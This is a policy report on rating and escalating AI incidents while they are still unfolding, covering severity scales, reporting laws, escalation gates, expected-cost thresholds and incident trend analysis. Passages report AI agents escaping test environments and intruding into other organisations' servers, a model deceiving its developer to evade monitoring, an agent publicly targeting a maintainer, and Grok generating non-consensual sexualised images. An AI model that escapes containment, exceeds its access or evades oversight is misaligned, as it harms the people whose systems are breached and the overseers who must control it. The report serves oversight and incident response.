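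A language-model pipeline produces these ratings in two steps (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). The model first reads the news reports, summarises the incident and lists the harms. A separate request then rates the severity of those harms without seeing the reports, because commentary in them had contributed to wrong ratings. This should make the rating less sensitive to a journalist's tone, but the second step cannot recover a harm that the first step missed. Spot-checks suggested that for about 20% of incidents, the rating was one or two points away from a human's. The tracker used a scale from 0 to 10 at the time and replaced it with the five levels in June 2025 (AI Incident Tracker, 2025), so the same gap would be more serious today.

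In the 2026 pilot, several of the eight language models tested matched or exceeded the human score for severity, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the pilot scored models and people differently. It compared each model with a consensus that the two reviewers had reached after discussion, but compared the reviewers only with each other. A consensus is usually easier to agree with because it contains less random error than one person's ratings. One model also gave the same answer 94% of the time when it repeated the pilot's classifications, but this doesn't show that it was accurate, since it could have repeated the same mistakes.

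Other studies suggest that people agree more readily on the kind of harm than on how bad it is or could become. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covered 1,331 incidents involving children and checked agreement on a random sample of 150. Agreement was acceptable for the category of harm but moderate for flags marking the worst cases. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, which is a different task from rating incidents. Only about 19% of the variation in their severity ratings reflected real differences between the responses.

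Averaging ratings from more experts would reduce random error. Starting from that 19%, the standard formula implies that reaching a reliability of 0.8, a common target, would take about 18 experts. Companies can't assemble that many at short notice outside working hours. These experts also disagreed partly because they held different views about what an AI system should do for someone in distress, and an average would hide that disagreement without resolving it.

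Drawing on more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues found that clearer definitions and examples reduced differences between annotators but did not remove them, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experience. They also argue that some uncertainty would remain even if reporting were mandatory, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. One taxonomy they describe marks each technical finding as "known" or "potential", so editors can upgrade or downgrade it later. Severity ratings could use the same labels.

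### Fukushima: from level 4 to level 7 in a month

Nuclear regulators have more experience rating accidents publicly as they unfold. The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Regulators separately rate harm to people and the environment, damage inside the plant, and the failure of safety layers, then publish the highest rating. Potential harm has limited weight, since an event in which safety layers failed but nothing worse happened can be rated no higher than level 3.

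After the tsunami of 11 March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator rated the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant three times:

| Date in 2011 | Rating | What the regulator was rating |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | 4, provisional | The first reactor in trouble |
| 18 March | 5, provisional | Core damage at three reactors, each rated separately |
| 12 April | 7, provisional | The estimated radioactive release from the whole site |

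Most of the release into the air had happened in March, so the rating rose from 5 to 7 mainly because of better estimates and because the site was counted as one event. Many people could easily have taken this correction as a sign that the accident was getting worse, as with the rising SARS death rate in Hong Kong.

The final rating of the Fukushima accident did not require a precise measurement. Japan's regulator estimated the release at 370,000 terabecquerels, a measure of radioactivity, and the country's Nuclear Safety Commission estimated 630,000. Level 7 begins at several tens of thousands, so even the lower estimate could have been several times too high without changing the rating. The 1986 Chernobyl accident released about 5.2 million terabecquerels, roughly eight to fourteen times as much, but was also rated level 7 because the scale goes no higher. Officials then had to explain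 why two such different accidents had the same rating.

The late revision made the earlier ratings look like an attempt to play down the accident. Japan still rated it level 4 when France's nuclear regulator put it at level 6 on 15 March and when American officials advised their citizens on 16 March to stay 80 km away. Seiji Shiroya, a member of the Nuclear Safety Commission, later said that an immediate level 7 rating could have caused panic. WHO had given a similar reason for holding back its SARS estimates. In the annual survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, trust in Japan's government fell from 51% to 25% after the disaster, but respondents were judging much more than the ratings, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the fall the revisions caused.

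The revisions brought the public rating into line with the evidence, and the last one included estimates of the release that outsiders could check. The low early ratings did less harm than they might have because the evacuation did not depend on them. The government ordered people within 20 km to leave on 12 March, when the rating was only 4. The regulator could have avoided some of the later suspicion by publishing a minimum and a plausible maximum, such as "at least 4, possibly 6 or higher".

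### One number or a profile

Managers can use a single severity number to rank incidents, and the number can trigger action automatically. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues that organisations cannot address every risk at once and need a way to set priorities. Its index combines severity rankings from many incidents to show which kinds of harm are most concentrated. The index needs only the order of the severity levels, so nobody has to decide how many times worse level 4 is than level 3. It is useful for setting policy, but it does not grade a single incident in progress.

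Reducing an incident's ratings to a single number always loses something important. An incident that is catastrophic in one of the MIT scale's ten categories and negligible in the other nine has a total of 14, whereas an incident with minor harm in all ten has a total of 20. Averaging has the same problem. Taking the highest rating, as MIT FutureTech told its forecasters to do, avoids it, but this is only valid if level 4 for privacy is as bad as level 4 for deaths. Mylius specifically declined to claim that levels are equivalent across categories. The highest rating also doesn't show how many categories were affected. Gomez and colleagues describe two incidents that reached level 3 in several categories but never level 4, although regulators treated the harm as severe.

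A profile keeps these differences visible by rating each kind of harm separately, as the MIT tracker already does with a chart for each incident that has one spoke per kind of harm. While an incident is unfolding, it is more important to separate realised harm from potential harm. When Gomez and colleagues assessed a database exposure on a platform for AI agents, they rated the realised harm at 2–3 and the potential harm at 4–5. A single rating of 3 would have hidden the reason to act, and a 5 would have implied damage that had not happened. But a profile takes longer to read, and raters agree so little that a one-level difference between two spokes may mean nothing.

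The payroll company could publish a short profile that leads with a range. On Friday night, it might report that known harm is at level 1, that privacy harm and financial loss could reach level 3, that it has not confirmed containment, and that the next review is at eight on Saturday morning. If the overnight search finds that the agent copied all 200,000 records, the rating for known harm rises to level 3, which is still within the range the company gave its clients on Friday.

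## Reporting laws and escalation triggers: acting before harm is confirmed

The payroll company's clients could see from its profile how bad the incident could become, but the profile would not oblige anyone to act. Reporting laws and escalation triggers create that obligation. Most AI laws so far work poorly for an incident in progress, because the duty to report usually begins only when someone knows of harm.

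### What each law counts as reportable

| Rule | Events a developer must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for most others |
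| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Serious incidents", as above | "Without undue delay" |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice | As above, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, 15 days for the rest |
| California, SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; some kinds of deception by a model against its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
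| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as California | 72 hours |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run a copy.)

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to Jones Walker (2025), a law firm, the reporting deadlines depend on the severity and type of incident. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the harm, and no later than the deadline. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later, which is useful when the severity is still unclear.

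Article 73 probably will not cover any AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest, because the EU's 2026 "omnibus" amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists incident reporting among the obligations expected to start in late 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a narrower postponement, covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, whereas Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Even on that reading, Article 73 has no systems to cover yet, because the postponed sections contain the test for whether a system is high-risk.

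Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55, already in force, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The code of practice sets deadlines in days, but only for companies that signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The omnibus also gives the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

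California's law has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computing used in training. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its reporting deadline is one-fifth as long as California's.

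### Duties that begin only once harm is known

Suppose the developer of the payroll agent's underlying model notices on Friday night that the agent is inside another company's server. Nobody has been hurt, nothing has broken, and nobody knows whether the agent copied any data. This is probably not a serious incident under the AI Act's definition. SB 53 would require the developer to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk, and it had happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The payroll company, which knows the most about the damage, has no duty to report under either law because both put that duty on developers.

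Gomez and colleagues identify this deception clause as the only trigger in the two laws that applies without confirmed harm. Breaches of fundamental-rights law are a partial exception, since a company can violate someone's rights without injuring them. The code of practice also comes close to having such a trigger, because a cybersecurity breach could trigger reporting before anyone knows what the intruder took.

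California's 24-hour reporting deadline is less useful than it sounds because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have happened. A developer that discovers its model weights have been stolen and fears an attack the next day has no duty to report the theft until the attack hurts someone.

The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a page introducing draft guidance on Article 73, lists early detection of risks as one of the article's aims. A reporting duty that applies only after harm has occurred can help detect risks early only in later incidents, not in the current one.

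Developers may also be unsure whether an event must be reported. OpenAI filed a serious incident report in Europe after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questioned whether the Act required it, while Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argued that it did but that future incidents may not be reportable. If specialists still disagree months later, a developer's staff are unlikely to settle the question overnight. Reporting anyway is the sensible choice, and the Commission has made this easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

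### Eight gates

Gomez and colleagues tried to write the kind of thresholds that RAND found missing for loss-of-control emergencies, but for the narrower decision of whether an incident needs an international response. Assessors ask these questions in order:

1. Was AI a cause, and how confident are the assessors?
2. Does the incident fall in an excluded area, such as military use?
3. Did AI help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control of the system?
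4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones?
5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and has it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

Assessors discard an incident if AI was not a cause or the area is excluded. They escalate immediately if the answer to question 3 is yes, even if nobody has found any harm. Otherwise, escalation usually requires harm at level 4 or above that also needs international coordination. Less severe incidents lead to an alert if they matter across borders or were informative near misses. In an alert, governments share information or offer help. A discarded incident can still be grave for one country, because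 discarding it means only that no international response is needed.

Gomez and colleagues modelled the immediate triggers on WHO's always-notify list. They justify these triggers on three grounds: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the cause and the resulting harm. Stolen weights are a good example, because the developer can see that they were stolen but not what the thief does with them.

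Question 4 lets assessors add up small incidents that share a cause. If agents with the same software fault steal a little money from each of 50 companies, no single theft comes near level 4, but the total might. The cause can be a technical fault, a model capability, or the context in which people use the model, and each type of cause has its own time window. The idea comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause.

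The irreversibility test has four stages: responders must contain the event, regain control, restore the technical systems, and return society to its earlier state. The payroll company might complete the first three by Monday if it cancels passwords and rebuilds its servers. But if the agent published the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, the company would still fail the fourth. Most severity scales treat irreversibility as part of the size of the harm, so responders using them can overlook a small permanent harm when there is also a large repairable one.

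### The trial on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the questions to ten incidents, asking at which gate each would have triggered escalation and what evidence was available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage with an AI coding tool | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
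| Sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Russian influence campaigns using generated news | Escalate | Shared cause, cross-border spread, irreversible effects |
| Russian network planting disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Shared cause, cross-border spread, irreversible effects |
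| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert | Below the severity threshold but relevant elsewhere |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Military systems for choosing targets | Discard | Excluded area |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police before a school shooting | Discard | AI was a possible source of warning, not a cause |

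Nobody independently decided what the right outcomes were, so the five escalations, two alerts and three discards don't measure the framework's accuracy. All ten incidents were also already well known. The trial therefore can't show how often the framework would miss a serious incident, or how many minor ones would trigger it.

The ricin case shows a problem with the order of the questions. AI help with a biological or chemical weapon is supposed to trigger immediate escalation, but assessors ask about causation first, and in the first days of an investigation they may not know whether the suspects used AI. It would be better for assessors to record the link as unconfirmed and move on to question 3. WHO's rules similarly don't require countries to establish whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate before they report it.

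Gomez and colleagues escalated the deepfake and chatbot cases because of their total severity, although neither reached level 4 in any single category. The written scale doesn't support that judgment. Escalating may well have been the right decision, but another team could apply the same thresholds and stop at an alert.

### Four design faults in current rules

The trial led Gomez and colleagues to four faults that make reporting rules miss incidents:

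- Rules wait for confirmed harm even when the developer can see only the cause.
- They assess incidents one at a time. SB 53, for example, has no provision for adding incidents together.
- Some thresholds are hard to test. To decide whether an AI system infringed fundamental-rights obligations, a developer would have to list the relevant obligations, decide what breaks each one, and find signs of this in its own data.
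- They assume that harm has a beginning and an end. A chatbot that slightly worsens many people's mental health all year never produces a separate event to report.

Precise numbers make a threshold testable, but they can also exclude serious harm. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users, which would fall below both of California's catastrophic thresholds. DORA's thresholds are lower and cover several measures: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, disruption lasting over 24 hours, at least two EU countries involved, or losses above €100,000. A firm can usually estimate these within days.

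One proposal for continuous harm is to follow the practice of banks, which expect some fraud every month and escalate only when losses exceed an agreed limit. The trigger would be an unusual change in the rate of harm. Companies would need to agree on definitions and measure the normal rate first. Otherwise, each developer could choose a baseline that suits it.

None of the binding AI rules reviewed requires companies to report near misses, although international aviation rules require investigations of them. This is a serious omission because the worst AI outcomes have not happened yet.

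Even a well-written trigger fails if the people who must apply it can't see the relevant facts. For most types of AI incident, developers see the first warning signs but have the least incentive to report them. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend preparing by first mapping who can observe each stage of an incident, then choosing measurable substitutes for vague legal tests. They also recommend arranging links with intelligence agencies in advance, because some state influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems and came to light through intelligence work and journalism.

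### The expected-cost rule

The payroll company's shutdown decision followed a rule that applies to any trigger. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss that acting now would avoid, and C the cost of acting. Responders should escalate when

p × L > C,

which is the same as saying that p must be above C/L.

L is usually smaller than the total damage. Suppose a developer suspects that one of its agents has escaped and could do $10 billion of harm. Suspending the model today would cost $20 million and prevent 40% of that harm, so L is $4 billion. The threshold is $20 million divided by $4 billion, or 0.5%.

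If better evidence is coming soon, the choice is between acting today and acting tomorrow. Suppose a search will show by tomorrow whether the agent escaped, and suspending the model then would still prevent 30% of the harm. Waiting costs an extra $1 billion if the escape is real and saves $20 million if it isn't. If p is the probability that the escape is real, acting today is better when p × $1 billion is greater than (1 − p) × $20 million, or when p is above about 2%. Between 0.5% and 2%, the developer should wait for the search. If the search would finish only after all the harm was done, the threshold would go back to 0.5%.

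People rarely know p this well during an incident, which is the main argument for fixing triggers in advance. Whoever writes the rule can decide calmly that, when someone steals the weights of a powerful model, p × L usually outweighs the burden of phoning the government. Staff then only have to recognise the theft, not estimate its consequences. Observable triggers also limit a misuse of the formula. If L includes human extinction, even a tiny probability can justify almost any response, so anyone who wants drastic action only has to imagine a worse catastrophe.

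### False alarms and cheap first steps

Of the alarms raised right at a 0.5% threshold, 199 in every 200 will be false. One objection is that people will stop responding long before a real alarm comes, as officials feared would happen with repeated flu warnings.

The formula can include this cost. Suppose each false alarm makes people one percentage point less likely to act on the next real one, when acting would save $4 billion. Each false alarm then costs $40 million on top of the $20 million suspension, and the threshold rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. The objection therefore justifies raising the threshold, but not waiting for certainty. The one percentage point is an assumption, since nobody has measured this effect for AI incidents.

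Responders can also start with steps that cost little and are easy to reverse. The payroll company could divide its $1 million shutdown, which would prevent a $20 million loss, into steps with these rough figures:

| Step | Extra cost | Extra loss prevented | Worth taking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the logs and call the agent's developer | $2,000 | $1 million | 0.2% |
| Cut the servers off from outside networks overnight | $50,000 | $9 million | 0.6% |
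| Shut down the service for the weekend | $950,000 | $10 million | 9.5% |

Compared with doing nothing, the shutdown was worthwhile even at the 6% chance of a second intrusion that remained after the thorough search. Once the company has taken the cheaper steps, 6% is too low to justify the extra cost of a shutdown. The company should still shut down after the hurried search, which left a 25% chance.

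Even steps that take little effort can do lasting damage. For example, nobody can take back a public warning once markets have reacted to it. Managers may also treat a phone call as a substitute for a shutdown. It would help to decide in advance what finding would lead to the next step, and when someone will check for it.

### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission has so far gone no further than requesting information about the summer's AI intrusions. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office judged them insufficient and then sent formal requests for information. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that such requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use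 models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of.

Formal investigations would be the next step. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) cited Bloomberg's unnamed sources in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reporting that investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales.

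OpenAI disclosed its intrusion in July, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. In its October requests, more than two months after the disclosure, the Office asked, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. It evidently still lacked a full account of who was affected, so it could not independently confirm containment in the strict sense.

An investigation can't undo those intrusions, so in the expected-cost rule, p is the chance of another escape and L is the harm that better containment would prevent. The information requests are easy to justify by that rule. Formal proceedings would cost the companies and the Commission much more, but could also produce evidence the companies did not volunteer.

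The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's exemption for work before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the argument may depend partly on whether a test is still internal once an agent reaches other people's computers. If the lawyers' reading prevails, the EU's reporting duties will not apply when developers first run their most capable models.

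### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and were not an immediate threat to the public. This is a hazard with no known harm, but the potential harm is very large because cryptography protects bank logins, private messages and much else.

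The US government had issued a warning three days earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies say the methods don't share the weaknesses.

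The two messages are compatible because replacing cryptography takes years, so an attack that is unlikely this month can still be worth preparing for now. Since organisations were going to switch anyway, C is only the extra cost of switching sooner. If a bank would pay $5 million more to finish in 2027 instead of 2030, and an attack in between would cost it $500 million, switching early is worthwhile if the probability of such an attack is above 1%. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

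A later switch also can't prevent some of the harm. Someone who records encrypted messages today may be able to read them once a practical attack exists. The theft would already have happened, but nobody would see its effects for years. The absence of known harm is also weak evidence of safety, because an attacker who could read traffic quietly would have little reason to reveal it.

The reporting laws would probably not have required anyone to report the discovery. No one has reported an injury, stolen weights or a model out of control, so it does not appear to meet California's or the EU's definition of a reportable incident. In the eight-gate framework it would lead to at most an alert, since it needs international coordination but has caused no recorded harm. Assessors might discard it at the first gate, because AI found the weaknesses but did not create them. The companies say they told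 the US government promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check how long the warning took.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also withholding the methods and the names of the affected algorithms. This makes an attack harder, but it prevents everyone else from estimating p or L. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes how people speculated online in the absence of details, with some fearing that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Some people also confused the secret findings with a paper on post-quantum methods that Anthropic published on 30 November. Outside cryptographers judged that paper interesting but not a threat to cryptography in use.

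Experts had to infer the severity from hints. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects several of their conclusions:

- Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said it had been briefed and advised people to assume that the two main kinds of current web encryption were affected.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the matter a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency.
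- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that there might be an attack on a common type of encryption that needs no quantum computer.
- Bruce Schneier, a security expert, reported hearing from a reliable source that a particular standard was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people.

A cryptographer may call a method broken if an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack would still take an impractical amount of computing. The government could have reduced the confusion without naming an algorithm by publishing a range, such as "weaker than intended, with no practical attack known", if that was true. A vague warning can also do harm. Bitcoin fell sharply, and Soghoian warns that a rushed switch could take important systems down.

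Deciding whether to restrict further research is harder. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report of 7 December, cites unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The sources also said the agency was considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at significant findings. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed reports on 8 December that it had asked for a pause.

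A pause reduces the chance that a finding leaks, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to make such decisions. The companies can resume work at any time, but defenders can't recover the lost time if researchers elsewhere find the same weaknesses during the pause. Anthropic and OpenAI make this argument in their statement, noting that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. A short pause with a fixed end date, while operators replace the most critical systems, would be easier to justify than an open-ended one.

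## Harm made of many small events: vehicle crashes, deepfakes and distressed chatbot users

Some AI harm has many victims but no single event that marks its start. Suppose a fault in the payroll company's software underpays each of 200,000 people by $2 a week. The total loss is $400,000 after one week and passes $1 million in the third, which moves it from level 2 to level 3 on the MIT scale even though nothing unusual happens that week. Someone who graded each payslip separately would give them all the lowest rating.

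Adding the payslips together requires deciding which events to group and over what period to count them, which isn't necessary for a single event. The same fault is at level 2 when counted over a fortnight and level 3 when counted over a year.

Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm a "standing condition". It differs from a hazard because the harm is already happening. A single deepfake image might rate only level 2 or 3, so their trial had to count such images together. They also found no way to tell whether the harm from an individual chatbot conversation would have happened without the AI. A continuous, worldwide harm always passes a test such as "has this crossed a border?", so a rule that relies on such a test will trigger a permanent alarm, or none if officials decide to ignore the condition.

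### Six phases and three corrections

Public health agencies face the same difficulty with a disease that never goes away, so they check whether there are more cases than usual. Abraham and colleagues applied this approach to the AI Incident Database, which held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. They place each type of incident in one of six phases, including "endemic", which means persistently present. The last column gives their results for self-driving cars over 128 months.

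| Phase | What is happening | Months, self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, perhaps because nobody detected any | 73 |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered incidents at a very low rate | 0 |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the technology | 16 |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate is steady and high, and safeguards have not reduced it | 13 |
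| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but safeguards have made them fewer and milder | 26 |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are few and mild, and safeguards are working | 0 |

Officials can use the phase to choose a response. They can monitor a type of incident while it is rare, but should send investigators at once if it is expanding rapidly or has become endemic without effective safeguards.

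Before assigning a phase, Abraham and colleagues correct the monthly counts for reporting delay, exposure and media attention.

Nowcasting corrects for reporting delay by dividing the number of incidents reported so far by the share that has usually arrived by that stage. For deepfakes, where 97.7% of recent incidents enter the database within four months, the team adjusted only the last four months and never multiplied a count by more than five. This kind of correction leaves a month with no reports at zero.

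Exposure means how much people use the technology. For self-driving cars, the team measured it in miles driven. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the team instead used the popularity of eight face-swapping and voice-cloning tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted the "stars" users gave each tool, and halved the weight of a star every two years because old tools fall out of use.

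The third correction allows for the possibility that journalists and database editors find more incidents when a subject is in the news. Abraham and colleagues measured attention to deepfakes by Google searches for the word. After adjusting for exposure and the trend over time, they found 88% more incidents in the database when searches were one standard deviation higher, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). People may also search more because there are more deepfakes, in which case the correction removes some of the real increase. The team did not apply this correction to self-driving cars because they judged bursts of coverage after a crash too short to matter.

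### Checking the method against California's crash reports

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues could therefore compare this nearly complete record with the database, which depends on news coverage.

The database had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, but the fitted delay curve has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average. Mileage figures were available for four of those years, when the cars drove 23.4 million miles in California. The database recorded 39 incidents in the same years, or 1.67 per million miles, but some of them happened outside California, so the state's true rate is lower. Over those four years, the monthly count was roughly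 flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall, though this could be chance.

The team then assigned a phase to each month twice, once from the database and once from California's reports. The two phases matched in 15.3% of 85 months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa is the unweighted form of the measure used for the MIT tracker's reviewers, and it treats every mismatch as equally serious:

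κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The database's agreement was only about 6% of the way from guessing to perfect. Late reporting doesn't explain the weak agreement, because shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation between the monthly counts only from 0.12 to 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The low kappa was partly inevitable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision every month, so the phases could not match in those 46 months. They matched in 13 of the other 39 months, which is a better rate, but the database was still wrong in two-thirds of them.

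In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. California's reports show that Cruise's collisions then fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But in the database, the risk from self-driving cars appears to rise after the suspension, because news coverage increased. A regulator using only the database could have concluded that the suspension had failed.

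Weighting the incidents by severity did not fix the analysis. Of the 75 incidents, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor and 3 substantial. None were rated severe, despite well-known fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018. The ratings came from a data field that seems to measure the effect on society or national security, so a death on the road could get a low rating.

Abraham and colleagues then read the incident reports as a panel of experts might. They left out Tesla, whose cars had human supervision, and a few small trials in other states. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival on California's roads by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after October 2023. They think two of these match the most important shifts in the statistical record.

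This is only weak evidence that expert panels would do better, because the readers had designed the study and had California's figures available. Their turning points also show when companies put more or fewer cars on the road, which is different from a change in how dangerous the cars were.

### Dating the shift in deepfakes

No agency keeps a mandatory count of deepfakes, so the database could not be checked against one. The database had 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw count stayed near zero until the end of 2022 and surged in 2023. After the corrections, the shift appears earlier, in March 2022, and the adjusted risk stays about 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run average for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the risk from deepfakes moved to a permanently higher level without a distinct outbreak.

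The shift is more certain than its date. With other reasonable settings, the same method puts the main break as early as September 2021 or as late as January 2023. The team links the March 2022 break to the release of convincing, easy-to-use tools such as Roop. But they also say Roop set off the surge of 2023, so it is a poor explanation for a change a year earlier.

From February to September 2025 the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate so far, but the adjusted risk was back near its average because the GitHub index had also grown. Either each use of the tools had become less likely to cause a recorded incident, or use of the tools had grown less than their GitHub stars.

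The phase labels show why Abraham and colleagues want experts to make the final decision. Under the six-phase rules, the whole period since March 2022 counts as "endemic, mitigated". The rules infer mitigation from a moderate rate that isn't rising, without using any information about safeguards. The team changed the label to "unmitigated" because no intervention had been shown to reduce the risk permanently.

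Experts can also judge whether anyone is able to respond, which statistics from an incident database can't show. Uber suspended its tests within days of the fatal crash in 2018, but nobody can recall software that thousands of anonymous people have already copied.

Abraham and colleagues also worry that a careless declaration could spread widely. In early 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "now a default business model". Four days later The Guardian ran a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale", which it attributed to a study. The team would prefer informed experts to declare the phase publicly, using the statistics as one input. The quality of the result would then depend on which experts were chosen, and nobody has yet tested whether two panels would declare the same phase.

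### Counting Grok's images while they were still appearing

The phase method counts incidents, but one incident can contain any number of events. Around the new year of 2026, the chatbot Grok produced millions of sexualised images of people. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries for this, both dated 23 January: *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) and *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). The incident count would have been one or two, so responders needed to know the number of images to judge the severity.

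Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. From late December, users asked it to undress people in photographs that others had posted, and Grok published the results in its replies. Requests rose sharply on 31 December after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini.

The first estimates were partial and gave no total. According to Indicator, the AI detection company Copyleaks saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December in the stream it was observing. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) then reported an analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour in Grok's posts over 24 hours on 5 and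 6 January.

Two estimates of the total appeared on 22 January. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used AI models to classify 525,000 images and checked some by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and estimated a total of 3 million sexualised images.

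The CCDH's figures, as given in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, are enough to work out the error range:

1. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, so the share is p = 12,995 ÷ 20,000, or 65.0%.
2. Grok made about 4.62 million images in the period, and 65.0% of that is 3.00 million.
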